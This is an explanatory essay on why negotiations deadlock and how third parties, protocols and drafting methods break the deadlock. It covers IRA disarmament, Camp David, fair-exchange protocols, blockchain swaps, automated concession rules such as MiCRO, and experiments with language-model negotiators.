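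In May 2000 the IRA agreed to let two outsiders, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspect some of its arms dumps. They made sure they would find out if anyone removed weapons. This came close to escrow, since the IRA kept the weapons but could not secretly use them. Power-sharing resumed at the end of the month, and the IRA disposed of its first weapons in October 2001.

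Britain suspended the government again in October 2002 over allegations of IRA spying. To restore it, the parties planned a sequence of announcements for 21 October 2003. Britain called an election, Sinn Féin's president, Gerry Adams, declared his opposition to violence, the IRA endorsed his speech, and de Chastelain confirmed that it had disposed of more weapons. Trimble was then supposed to commit his party to sharing power. But the IRA had insisted on confidentiality, so de Chastelain could not give quantities. Trimble halted the sequence because he needed details to persuade unionist voters, and de Chastelain's own certainty was not enough. In the election a month later, his party lost its lead among unionists to Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the 1998 agreement.

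In 2004 Paisley demanded photographs of the IRA's disarmament, which the IRA refused because it considered them a humiliation. On 26 September 2005 the commission announced that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use. The commission had compared the weapons with British and Irish security forces' estimates of the IRA's arsenal, and a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister had watched the process. Paisley still objected to the lack of photographs. His party did not enter government with Sinn Féin until May 2007, after Sinn Féin had also agreed to support the police.

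The commission gave the IRA a way to disarm without handing its weapons to Britain, but could not make it want to disarm. The IRA first disposed of weapons weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had turned American opinion further against terrorism. It finished disarming after losing support in Ireland and the United States over a bank robbery and a killing, both blamed on its members.

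### Twenty-three drafts at Camp David

Carter brought President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David on 5 September 1978. In an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, the US ambassador to Egypt, Hermann Eilts, recalls warning Carter that the two should meet only socially. Carter instead had Sadat read Egypt's proposal aloud while Begin listened impatiently. Within days the two leaders had stopped speaking to each other, and Carter carried proposals between them, according to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site.

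Once a government has presented its own text, it finds the text hard to change because each change looks like a retreat, and it may wait for the other side to retreat first. In the *single-text* method, a mediator writes a draft, both sides criticise it, and the mediator revises it until no further improvement seems possible. This avoids the problem because a government concedes nothing by criticising someone else's draft. Researchers have since tried having language models write the drafts.

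Carter authorised an American draft on 8 September, to be shown to Begin and then to Sadat, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*. The next day he listed the elements he considered necessary for an agreement. Brookings (2016) dates the first American proposal to 10 September. Wagner counts 23 drafts in thirteen days. If the first appeared on 10 September, the sixth day, the Americans must have revised it about three times a day. Carter also wrote his own draft on the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967.

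According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American delegation had two teams. Carter led one, which negotiated with the senior politicians. The other, made up of experts, analysed both sides' positions and suggested wording to bridge them. Sadat had also given Carter a private list of possible concessions. A mediator can keep such a list confidential and use it only when the other side is ready to compromise.

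On 17 September Carter presented the last draft as final, and both leaders accepted it. They signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and Israel completed its withdrawal from the Sinai in 1982. The drafting method was only one reason for this outcome, as the United States also offered large amounts of aid and helped build new air bases in Israel to replace those in the Sinai. Sadat, at least, evidently wanted American involvement. He turned down the Israeli defence minister's suggestion that they make a deal without the Americans, according to a memoir quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*.

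Wagner warns that a single text can draw negotiators into details too early, and that the mediator will probably have to end the process with an ultimatum. Haste can also leave disagreements unresolved. Carter believed that Begin had promised to build no new settlements in the West Bank during the later talks on Palestinian self-rule, while Begin said he had promised only a three-month freeze. The official record does little to settle the question because it has no memoranda for many of Carter's meetings.

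### Why a fair exchange needs a third party

Computer scientists have studied the same problem with digital goods. If two companies exchange signatures on a contract over a network, whichever sends first may get nothing back. A *fair exchange* protocol must guarantee that an honest party never gives up its item without receiving the other's. In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved that no deterministic protocol can give two distrustful parties this guarantee without a trusted third party.

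*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, retells the proof. In essence, the proof concerns the message that first gives A enough information to obtain B's item. If B can already obtain A's item just before sending that message, B could stop there and leave A with nothing. If B can't, A could stop as soon as the message arrives and leave B with nothing. Every protocol that completes the exchange must include such a message, so every protocol has a point at which one side can cheat.

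In 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner gave another proof that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party. They linked it to the problem of getting computers to agree when messages can take any length of time and a machine may fail. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is still impossible on a network with fixed time limits unless there is a process that everyone trusts from the start.

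The 1980 proof assumes that a single message makes the difference between having nothing and having everything. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) avoids this assumption with a protocol that uses random choices and releases secrets one bit at a time. A party missing the last few bits can find them by trying every combination, and each missing bit doubles the work. If one side stops early, it is at most one bit ahead, so the other needs about twice as much computing time to finish. This is stepwise exchange with very small steps. The protocol is only approximately fair, leaves a very small chance of successful cheating, and assumes that both sides have similar computers.

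The theorem means that no order of steps can guarantee two governments against every kind of cheating. This doesn't prove that they need a mediator, because a government only needs to think good faith likely enough to justify the risk.

### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

A third party that handles every exchange is slow and expensive. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner call a protocol "optimistic" if it needs the third party only when someone tries to cheat or a computer crashes. Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* gives a simple example in which Alice wants a receipt from Bob for a message she sends him.

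Alice encrypts the message so that only an electronic post office can open it, and sends it to Bob. He signs a receipt for the sealed message and returns it. Alice then sends him the readable version. If she doesn't, Bob takes the sealed message and his signed receipt to the post office, which opens the message for him and sends the receipt to Alice, so that he can't get the message without giving a receipt. Since neither gains by cheating, the post office should seldom be needed.

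The third party must be able to complete the exchange without the cheating party's help, as the post office can, or have enough leverage to force that party to comply, as *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) points out. The Algiers Accords met this requirement for American claims against Iran. The tribunal acted only on disputes the parties had failed to settle, and the security account could pay winning claimants even if Iran refused to.

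### Three-way swaps on a ledger

A blockchain is a shared public ledger that no single user can alter. Its users can publish small programs, called smart contracts, that hold an asset and transfer it when certain conditions are met. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) shows how to use these contracts for a three-way trade. Alice wants Carol's car, Carol wants bitcoins from Bob, and Bob wants another digital currency from Alice. As with the three river states, no two of them can make a trade that satisfies both.

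Alice chooses a secret number and publishes a scrambled version of it, which anyone can use to check the number but not to work it out. The three then take turns locking their assets in contracts. Each contract transfers its asset if the recipient supplies the secret before a deadline, and otherwise returns it to the owner. Each unit of time in the deadlines below is long enough for one person to publish something and another to notice it.

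| Order of locking | Asset | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's currency | Bob | 6 |
| 2 | Bob's bitcoins | Carol | 5 |
| 3 | Title to Carol's car | Alice | 4 |

Once all three contracts are in place, Alice uses the secret to claim the car. Her claim reveals the secret to Carol, who uses it to claim the bitcoins. That reveals it to Bob, who claims Alice's currency. If the last two contracts to expire, those holding the bitcoins and Alice's currency, had the same deadline, Carol could claim the bitcoins at the final moment and leave Bob no time to collect. If anyone stops during the locking stage, everyone gets a refund, while a person who stops during the claiming stage harms only themselves.

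Herlihy proves that a swap like this can work for a larger group if every member can be reached from every other by following the transfers. The closed loop that causes a circular wait therefore also makes the swap possible. But the swap can be hard to organise. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (2024) notes that working out the steps for an arbitrary network involves a problem with no known fast solution.

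Blockchain swaps are consistent with the 1980 theorem because the ledger serves as the third party. *DEXO* (2025) describes smart contracts as filling that role, and *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) treats the blockchain as the arbiter. Even with refunds, a participant can tie up everyone else's assets while waiting to see whether prices move, and then drop out.

Herlihy's result also assumes that the ledger records every transfer of value, including the transfer of a car title in his example. In the river case, C could write off B's debt through a ledger entry, but a ledger entry can't open A's dam. Someone would have to report that the water had arrived, and the three states would have to trust that report.

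### What can't go into escrow

A third party can protect an exchange if it can supply the promised item itself or take back an item already delivered. Pagnia and colleagues conclude from this that a party should deliver second if the third party can supply the item it owes, and first if the third party can take that item back. The Algiers Accords followed this rule. Algeria could supply the money owed to Iran, so Iran released the hostages before it was paid.

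| Concession | What a third party can do |
|---|---|
| Money, gold or a signed legal document | Hold it and deliver it |
| Weapons or nuclear material | Store it, or seal it where it is |
| Territory | Govern it temporarily, as the UN did in western New Guinea in 1962–63 |
| Secret information | Hold it sealed, but not make anyone forget it |
| A ceasefire or a halt to uranium enrichment | Monitor it |
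| Sharing power, or a future parliament's vote | Report whether it happens |

The concessions in the last two rows can't go into escrow because they consist of future conduct. The IRA could put its weapons under seal, but unionists could not deposit years of working with Sinn Féin. A government can instead deposit money that it will forfeit if it breaks its word. But the money is fair compensation only if the other side values it as much as the promised conduct, and few governments would put a price on a ceasefire.

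Some concessions remain unsafe even in escrow. Pagnia and colleagues warn that an exchange can't be fair if one party can later take back its item without the third party's approval. American sanctions relief under the 2015 Iran deal was such a concession, and no escrow agent could have stopped a later president from reimposing the sanctions.

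## Deadlock among programmed negotiating agents

Escrow and verification address the fear that the other side will not deliver. Computer scientists who study automated negotiation usually assume that programs will carry out any deal they make, and ask how programs with different aims can reach one. Such programs can still deadlock, because each follows a rule about when to concede, and the rules may leave all of them waiting for another to concede.

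### Offers that can only improve

A *protocol* is the set of public rules for who may make which move, and when. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin formalised ordinary haggling in 1994 as the *monotonic concession protocol*, which *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) explains for students. Two programs, called agents, make proposals at the same time. In each later round, an agent either repeats its last proposal or replaces it with one that the other agent prefers. The talks succeed as soon as one agent rates the other's proposal at least as highly as its own. If both agents repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks fail and both get nothing.

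Talks under this protocol always end, because there are only so many deals to propose. But they can end in failure even when both agents would have preferred any of those deals to nothing, so the agents need a way to decide who concedes next. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested one in 1930. Each agent calculates its willingness to risk a breakdown:

risk = (value of own offer − value of the other's offer) / value of own offer

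The agent with the lower risk concedes. An agent's risk is the highest chance of failure that it can reasonably accept. Suppose A values its own offer at 10 and B's at 6. A can have 6 for certain, or it can hold out for 10 and risk getting nothing. Holding out is worth more on average only if the chance that B will refuse is below 40 per cent, so A's risk is 0.4. If B values its own offer at 10 and A's at 2, B's risk is 0.8, and A concedes.

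A should concede just enough to make B's risk lower than its own. A new offer worth 9 to A and 7 to B would do this, because A's risk becomes 3/9, or 0.33, and B's becomes 0.3. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that comparing risks this way is equivalent to multiplying the two agents' values for each offer and having the agent whose offer has the lower product concede. At the start, A's offer has a product of 20 and B's has 60. After A's concession the products are 63 and 60, so B concedes next. The agents finish with the deal that has the highest product, the same measure that determined how very patient states divided the northern fishing ground.

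Ties cause trouble at the last step. Suppose A's offer is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, and B's offer is worth 6 to A and 10 to B. Both risks are 0.4, so both agents should concede, and a coin toss then picks one of the two offers. But one concession would be enough, so an agent that expects the other to obey the rule does better by holding out. If both hold out, they get nothing. They can protect themselves by choosing at random whether to concede. In this example each would concede three times in four, so the talks would fail one time in 16.

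The agents also need to know a lot about each other. B can easily check whether A's new offer is better for B, but A can't make a concession deliberately without knowing what B wants. Agents may lie. Endriss describes two postal workers, Ann and Bob, who share out their deliveries to save walking. If both are honest, a coin toss decides who saves 4 units of distance and who saves 2. If Bob hides one of his letters, the calculation produces a single best deal, in which Bob always saves the 4 units.

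Engineers still use these rules. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) applies Zeuthen's reasoning to reorganising large computer programs. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that bargains over freight prices with the help of a language model. When market prices shift during the talks, an ordinary concession formula can produce an offer below the previous one, so the designers added a correction to prevent this. Such a correction doesn't suit every negotiation, because someone buying fruit that is going off has a good reason to offer less each day.

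### Conceding to more than one opponent

Between two agents, a concession is an offer the other likes better, but among three, an offer can please one opponent and hurt the other. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) compares seven possible definitions of a concession to a group. Some of these definitions can produce a deadlock in which agents are willing to concede but no available move counts as a concession.

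Suppose three states have to choose which of their capitals will host a joint office. Each prefers its own, has no preference between the other two, and would accept either rather than have no office. If a concession must make both opponents better off, no state can make one, because when the first state switches to the second's capital, the second gains but the third is no better off. A looser rule, under which a concession has to help one opponent and harm none, would allow the switch.

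| A new offer counts as a concession if it is | Can deadlock with three or more agents? | Can the other agents check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better for every opponent | Yes | Yes, each checks for itself |
| Better for one opponent and no worse for the rest | Unknown | Only if they tell each other |
| Better for at least one opponent | No, but the talks may never end | Only if they tell each other |
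| Better for the opponents' total | No | No |
| Better for whichever opponent would do worst | Yes | No |
| Better for the product of the opponents' values | Only if some deals are worth zero to someone | No |
| Worse for the agent that makes it | No | No |

Endriss originally classed the second definition as prone to deadlock but withdrew the supporting example in an *Errata* notice and now treats the question as open.

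Each opponent can check only one of the definitions alone, and it is one of those that can deadlock. A definition based on the opponents' total never deadlocks, but nobody can tell whether an agent has met it without knowing everyone's private values. Designers who want to avoid deadlock may therefore have to rely on the agents' honesty or on an outsider to whom all the agents reveal their values.

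Zeuthen's rule can also fail with three agents. In one of Endriss's examples, agent 1's proposal is worth 10 to itself and 9 to each of the others. Agents 2 and 3 each value their own proposal at 10 and the other's at 5, while agent 1 values both of those at 8. If each agent calculates its risk against the offer it likes least, agent 1 has a risk of 0.2 and the others have 0.5, so under the rule agent 1 must concede. But if agent 1 switches to agent 2's proposal, agent 3 still refuses, and agent 1 must concede again. Agents 2 and 3 could reach a deal with agent 1 by accepting its original proposal, which is worth only 1 less to each of them than their own. As a possible remedy, Endriss suggests requiring concessions only from agents whose concession would have some effect.

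### Package, parallel or sequential talks

The protocols so far treat each proposal as a complete deal, but designers have to decide whether agents should negotiate the issues together or separately. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) compares three procedures for two agents. In the package deal, the agents negotiate all the issues together. In the simultaneous procedure, they divide the issues into groups and negotiate the groups in parallel, without trading between them. In the sequential procedure, they settle one group before they open the next.

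The agents make alternating offers, as in Rubinstein's model, but with a deadline. In the final round, the agent making the offer can claim everything, because the other gets nothing by refusing. Both agents work backwards from that outcome.

One of the paper's examples has two rounds and three issues, worth 1, 2 and 3 to A and 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to B. Every issue loses half its value after the first round. If A's opening offer fails, B will take everything that remains, which is worth 0.875 to B, so A has to offer B that much in the first round. If the agents negotiate all three issues as a package, A can give B the whole 0.875 from the first issue and keep 5.125. If they negotiate only the third issue separately, A must give up half of it. That half is worth 1.5 to A but only 0.125 to B, and A finishes with 3.75.

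Fatima and colleagues prove that neither agent can do better under another procedure than under the package when the same agent opens. In this example, B gets 0.875 under both procedures and A takes the entire gain, so B has no reason to argue for the package. The same method gives the results when B opens.

| Who makes the first offer | Package (A, B) | Third issue separate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
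| A | 5.125, 0.875 | 3.75, 0.875 |
| B | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.25 |
| Average if a coin toss decides | 4.06, 1.19 | 3.38, 1.06 |

Before a coin toss decides who will open, both agents expect more from negotiating all the issues as a package than from negotiating them in sequence, because the later groups of issues lose value by being delayed. They could therefore agree to the package before the toss. Once they know who will open, the other agent no longer gains by agreeing.

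The package remains best when the agents are unsure of each other's values. If each agent could have one of r sets of values, it makes the offer that looks best given what it believes, and each refusal rules out one possibility. If the deadline allows, the agents agree by round 2r − 1, which is the fifth round if r is 3. With the package or parallel talks, this limit covers every issue. In sequential talks, each group of issues can take that long, so four groups might need about 20 rounds if r is 3. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation*, a companion paper, also finds the package best when agents don't know each other's deadlines.

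Other assumptions can favour the sequential procedure. Fatima and colleagues cite a 1996 model by Bac and Raff with no deadline, in which one agent does not know how patient the other is. Under some conditions, agents in that model do best by taking the issues in turn.

Negotiating issues as a package takes more computing than negotiating them in parallel groups, though often not much more. If the agents know each other's values, the work grows in proportion to the number of issues times the number of rounds. A package of 20 issues over 10 rounds takes 200 units of work, compared with 50 for parallel groups of five. With three possible sets of values for each agent, the package takes about 20,000 units, which is still trivial for a modern computer. The work can grow much faster if the two agents value many issues in the same proportions, because many packages are then equally good. Three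 such issues give 6 orders to compare, and ten give more than 3.6 million.

These estimates also assume that the value of a package is the sum of separate amounts for each issue. If the issues interact, the agents can only approximate the best package and may miss a deal that both would prefer. When the values do simply add up, programs largely avoid the difficulty that leads people to negotiate issues one at a time.

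Deadlock can't occur in this model because an agent accepts even a final offer of nothing, though governments regularly refuse much better offers.

### Agreeing on the agenda

In *Optimal Negotiation of Multiple Issues in Incomplete Information Settings* (2004), Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings let the agents choose which issues to negotiate. They consider two issues and ask which each agent would want to include. As in Sebenius's account of linkage, adding an issue can create a deal or spoil one. The agents disagree about including an issue only when it would help one of them at the other's expense.

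The agents therefore often want the same agenda and procedure, but they may not realise it because neither knows enough about the other's values. They could argue over what to discuss even though they would both choose the same list. Fatima and colleagues left it to later work to design a way for the agents to discover that they agree.

Agents can also choose the order of issues as they go, instead of fixing it in advance. A paper by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings examines a mixture of the two, in which the issues are divided into stages before the talks begin and the agents decide which issue to take next within each stage. This would leave the parties fewer decisions about order to make beforehand, but they could still disagree about which issues belong in the first stage.

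### Three agents that wait for each other

The clearest example of programs stuck in a loop comes from a simple negotiator called MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". Dave de Jonge introduced it in 2022 for talks between two agents. MiCRO ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself. It proposes the best one first, then moves one place down the list each time its opponent makes a new offer. If it has already made more different offers than its opponent, it repeats a randomly chosen earlier offer. It accepts any offer that is better than no deal and at least as good as the worst it is currently willing to make.

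MiCRO doesn't estimate its opponent's preferences and needs only a ranking of its own. It still came second of 15 entrants in a 2023 international competition for negotiating programs.

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends the MiCRO strategy to groups, where an agent needs a rule for whose offers to match. An agent that matched its most generous opponent would be easy to exploit, because a third agent could refuse to concede while the other two conceded to each other. Matching the average has a similar weakness. Each agent therefore makes a new offer only when it has made no more offers than its least active opponent.

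This caution can stop the talks. The agents take turns either accepting the latest offer or making another one, and a deal requires all of them to accept. Suppose agents 1 and 3 have each made five different offers and agent 2 has made four.

1. Agent 1 is ahead of agent 2, so it makes no new offer and repeats an old one.
2. Agent 2 is free to make its fifth offer. But it prefers agent 1's offer to the one it was about to make, so it accepts. Its count stays at four.
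3. Agent 3 rejects agent 1's offer. It is also ahead of agent 2, so it repeats one of its own old offers.

The turn passes back to agent 1 and nothing has changed. Agents 1 and 3 are waiting for agent 2 to make a new offer, while agent 2 keeps accepting offers that agent 3 rejects. The loop may end by chance if agent 1 repeats an offer that agent 2 likes less than its own next one. If agent 2 prefers all of agent 1's old offers to its own next one and agent 3 rejects them all, the loop can continue until time runs out.

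Agents 2 and 3 are waiting for each other, and agent 1 cannot move until they do, like the fourth state that was waiting for A in the river example. Agent 2 has made a concession by accepting a deal it likes less than its favourites, but the others count only proposals as concessions.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues fixed this by counting the different deals each agent has proposed or accepted. When agent 2 accepts agent 1's offer, agent 2's count rises to five. All three counts are then equal, so agents 1 and 3 can make new offers. If every agent uses this rule, their counts never differ by more than one. The two-agent version doesn't need this fix because the first acceptance ends the talks.

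### How the repaired version performed

The researchers tested the repaired MiCRO against three past winners of the same competition. They used ten scenarios, including a holiday, a dinner and a car purchase, and tried every combination of three agents, including combinations that repeated an agent. Each of the 20 combinations negotiated six times per scenario so that every agent had each set of preferences. Scores run from 0 to 100.

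| Agent | Average score | Average score when there was a deal | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 87.53 | 92.62% |
| AgreeableAgent (2018 winner) | 80.46 | 81.70 | 98.33% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 79.59 | 88.07 | 89.64% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 75.84 | 76.51 | 99.00% |

MiCRO scored highest on average, although its lead over AgreeableAgent is small enough to be due to chance. It conceded less than AgreeableAgent and Atlas3, and more of its talks failed. Even with the loop removed, about 7 per cent of its negotiations ended without a deal. The tournament included only the repaired version, so the results don't show how often the loop would have occurred without the repair.

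The researchers also asked whether an agent would gain by switching to one of the other three strategies. Three MiCROs average 83.69 each, and none can do better by switching alone. The same is true of three PonPokos, although they average only 74.60 each and would all gain by switching to MiCRO together. If just one switches, it gets 74.35, slightly less than before. If a second also switched, its score would fall from 69.27 to 63.13. Only the third would gain by switching, from 61.46 to 83.69. The owners of three PonPokos would therefore disagree about who should switch first.

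### How closely this resembles diplomacy

Governments can follow a cautious strategy like MiCRO's. A government that matches only the concessions of its least forthcoming opponent keeps the others from exploiting it, but one inactive member can then hold up everyone. Governments can also overlook a concession because it takes an unexpected form, just as the first version of MiCRO did not count acceptances as concessions.

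But the cause of the loop is much simpler than most causes of deadlock in diplomacy. None of the three agents fears that another will cheat or has to answer to critics at home. An offer binds an agent only if all the others accept it, and the simulation then gives each agent its share of the deal at once. The MiCRO loop concerns the order in which agents make offers, whereas Washington and Tehran were arguing over who would carry out concessions first.

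Yolum and Singh (2007) come closer to that problem. They study agents that must fulfil the commitments they make to each other. Agents that commit or deliver too readily expose themselves to risk, while agents that are too cautious may deadlock. A government asked to move first faces the same choice, and a better way of counting offers would not remove the risk.

Three diplomats repeating the same exchange would soon notice and try something else, but MiCRO has no way to recognise a loop. However, someone can change a program's rules directly, whereas diplomats would have to be persuaded to negotiate differently. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues removed a circular wait by altering one definition.

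They could do this because they controlled all the copies of MiCRO. If the three agents had different owners and only agent 1's owner adopted the new count, agent 1 would make one more offer, which would put it ahead of agent 3, and it could then stop again. All the agents that are holding back would have to adopt the change. Their owners might refuse if they thought the new count gave too much credit for acceptances.

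### Who chooses the protocol

A protocol can affect what each side gets, so the parties may disagree about it as they do about an agenda. In the example from Fatima and colleagues, each agent gets more from the package if it makes the first offer. Each would therefore insist on going first, and if neither gave way, the talks would not start.

Endriss raises the same difficulty about a protocol with only one round. Both agents submit a proposal, and the proposal with the higher product of the two agents' values wins. The protocol is quick and leads to much the same deals as Zeuthen's rule, and neither agent gains by departing from the obvious strategy. Yet Endriss asks, "why should anyone accept to use such a protocol?" People are used to making small concessions and watching for a response. A government might also dislike a procedure that gives it only one chance and relies on both sides'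 true values.

The makers of negotiating software could agree on a standard before their products have anything specific to negotiate. A company that expects to be the buyer in some deals and the seller in others has little reason to demand rules that favour buyers. It is like the two agents before the coin toss, when both prefer the package. One company could also run the platform where the programs meet and impose a protocol, if users trusted it not to favour itself.

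Governments entering a particular negotiation usually know which side they will be on, as Pakistan did when it held up the fissile material talks in 2009. Such a state would examine a proposed protocol for software agents with its own side in mind, and under a consensus rule it could veto the protocol. States might find it easier to agree on a protocol for a long series of minor negotiations, in which each could expect to win some and lose others, than on one for a single treaty where they already know who is ahead.

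## Language models as negotiators and mediators

MiCRO deadlocked because its designers had specified exactly when it could concede. A language model follows instructions in ordinary prose rather than a fixed formula, and it has habits from its training, so two of these agents can deadlock for more reasons. The models may refuse too readily, the protocol may leave them too little time or no safe move, or their principals (the people, firms or states they represent) may have given them instructions that no deal can satisfy.

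These causes need different remedies. An engineer can retrain or replace a model, and the parties can agree on a new protocol, but only the principal can change the instructions. Researchers can tell the causes apart by changing one and keeping the other two fixed, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to doing so. Most of these experiments used models that were small or dated by the end of 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the best current systems.

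### Habits of the model

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,049 games among 15 agents. In each game, one agent held $100 and another tried to raise money from it for a cause. The holder was told to keep as much as possible but could give some away if that seemed reasonable. Every agent played both roles against every other. Which agent held the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in the amount given, and which agent asked for it explained 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent.

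All the holders had the same instructions, but the share of games in which they refused the opening request ranged from 27 per cent to nearly all. Training could change this behaviour in either direction. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never had to decline anything, the share of its money that it gave away rose from 12 to 84 per cent. Training another small model to imitate two holders that never lost reduced the share it gave away from 95 to 1 per cent.

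The holder gained nothing by giving in this game, so refusing was sensible and blocked no mutually beneficial deal. But a model with the same habit might also refuse the first step of an exchange that would benefit both sides. Conceding readily is dangerous too. Holders whose first concession was $5 or less eventually gave away everything in 4 per cent of games, compared with 95 per cent for those that began with more than $50. This doesn't prove that the first concession caused the rest, since a compliant model would make both. Still, a government worried that one concession will lead to others would not want a compliant agent to represent it.

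The order in which offers arrive can also bias models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers in a simulated market of restaurants and building contractors. They accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60 per cent, and chose the third proposal 13 per cent of the time. Because the assistants did not wait to compare offers, the first one had a much larger advantage than in Rubinstein's model. If governments used agents like these, they would compete to make the first offer while still refusing to make the first concession.

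*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports a similar effect in price bargaining, where early offers pull the final price towards them. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language model agents information about their partner's preferences. The agents understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered something the partner valued without asking for something they valued themselves. When the researchers made them state a trade before each offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Failing to make such trades is a serious weakness when negotiating a package deal, which depends on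 them.

### Clocks, message formats and turns

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract covering several issues. The deadline was four, five or six minutes, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. Some pairs learned only the total time at the start, while others also saw the seconds remaining at every turn. Each figure below comes from 300 negotiations.

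| Model | Deals when told the total time once | Deals when shown the time left at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |

When the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations, even with only five messages. Its messages under a time limit averaged 93 words. Five messages of that length would take just over three minutes, so even the shortest deadline left enough time for five messages. The countdown hardly changed the value of the offers, but it made agents far more likely to accept them.

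No single fix worked for every model. Repeated warnings to act urgently, without a number, helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did. In later runs, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to estimate the elapsed time. GPT-5.1-chat-latest then closed 36 per cent of its deals, against 24 per cent with a countdown, but GPT-5-mini closed only 14 per cent, against 35 per cent. They did not test people under the same conditions. Diplomats rarely lose a treaty because they lose track of time, but companies whose agents trade within minutes could lose many deals this way.

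Taking turns can prevent a circular wait. *DPBench* (2026) tests models on the dining philosophers, a puzzle from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits for a neighbour and nobody eats. When the models acted one at a time, four of the six tested avoided deadlock completely. When they acted simultaneously, the result depended on whether they could talk before committing themselves, what strategy their instructions suggested and the number of agents. Adjusting these factors brought the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer, close to zero. Both the protocol and the models' habits contributed to the failures, since some agents waited by default rather than because they were caught in a true circular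 wait.

A stricter message format may also help, though the evidence is weaker. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two Llama models on a problem with the same structure as the two fishing grounds. With 100 units of each good, the best division was worth 400 in total and an equal split was worth 300. Each model negotiated 30 times in free conversation, 30 times with fixed message types, and 30 times with fixed message types and a program that checked each message against the rules before passing it on.

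Both models always reached agreement with fixed messages, and nearly always did in free conversation. The smaller model's measured rate in free conversation was 90 per cent, but when the researchers read the three failed transcripts, they found that their software had missed real agreements in two of them, so the true rate was about 97 per cent (29 of 30). The quality of the deals was a bigger problem. In free conversation, successful pairs got about 75 per cent of the possible value, the same as if they had split everything equally. The fixed format raised this to about 84 per cent for the larger model but hardly changed it for the smaller one. Checking the messages made the smaller model's results more consistent.

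Albayaydh and Zhao also asked three agents to divide five tasks, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. The agents had six rounds to agree on exactly the same assignment. They also had to use a strict format, which an error had imposed even on the condition meant to be free of it. The researchers kept no transcripts, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from having a third party.

Some protocols give agents a good reason to refuse. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between pairs of models, players accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefire offers and 1 of 14 peace offers. A ceasefire stopped conventional attacks for three turns but not nuclear launches, so accepting one gave the opponent time to finish its bomb. Peace earned each side one point and victory earned three, so a player that expected to win was right to refuse. A more agreeable model would have lost more often. A ceasefire that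 also froze weapons programmes would have been less dangerous to accept.

### What the principal asks for

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* on a competition in which 253 entrants each wrote a prompt for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The resulting agents all faced one another in about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job or the sale of a chair.

Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached deals more often, and so earned more points overall in the tenancy and job talks, but they earned less from each deal than colder agents did. Agents with dominant instructions earned more from each deal but created less value with their partners. A principal can therefore reduce the risk of impasse by accepting a smaller share. The agent in the best all-round entry had instructions to prepare thoroughly in writing before each negotiation. It reached agreement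 81 per cent of the time and still ranked near the top for the value it claimed.

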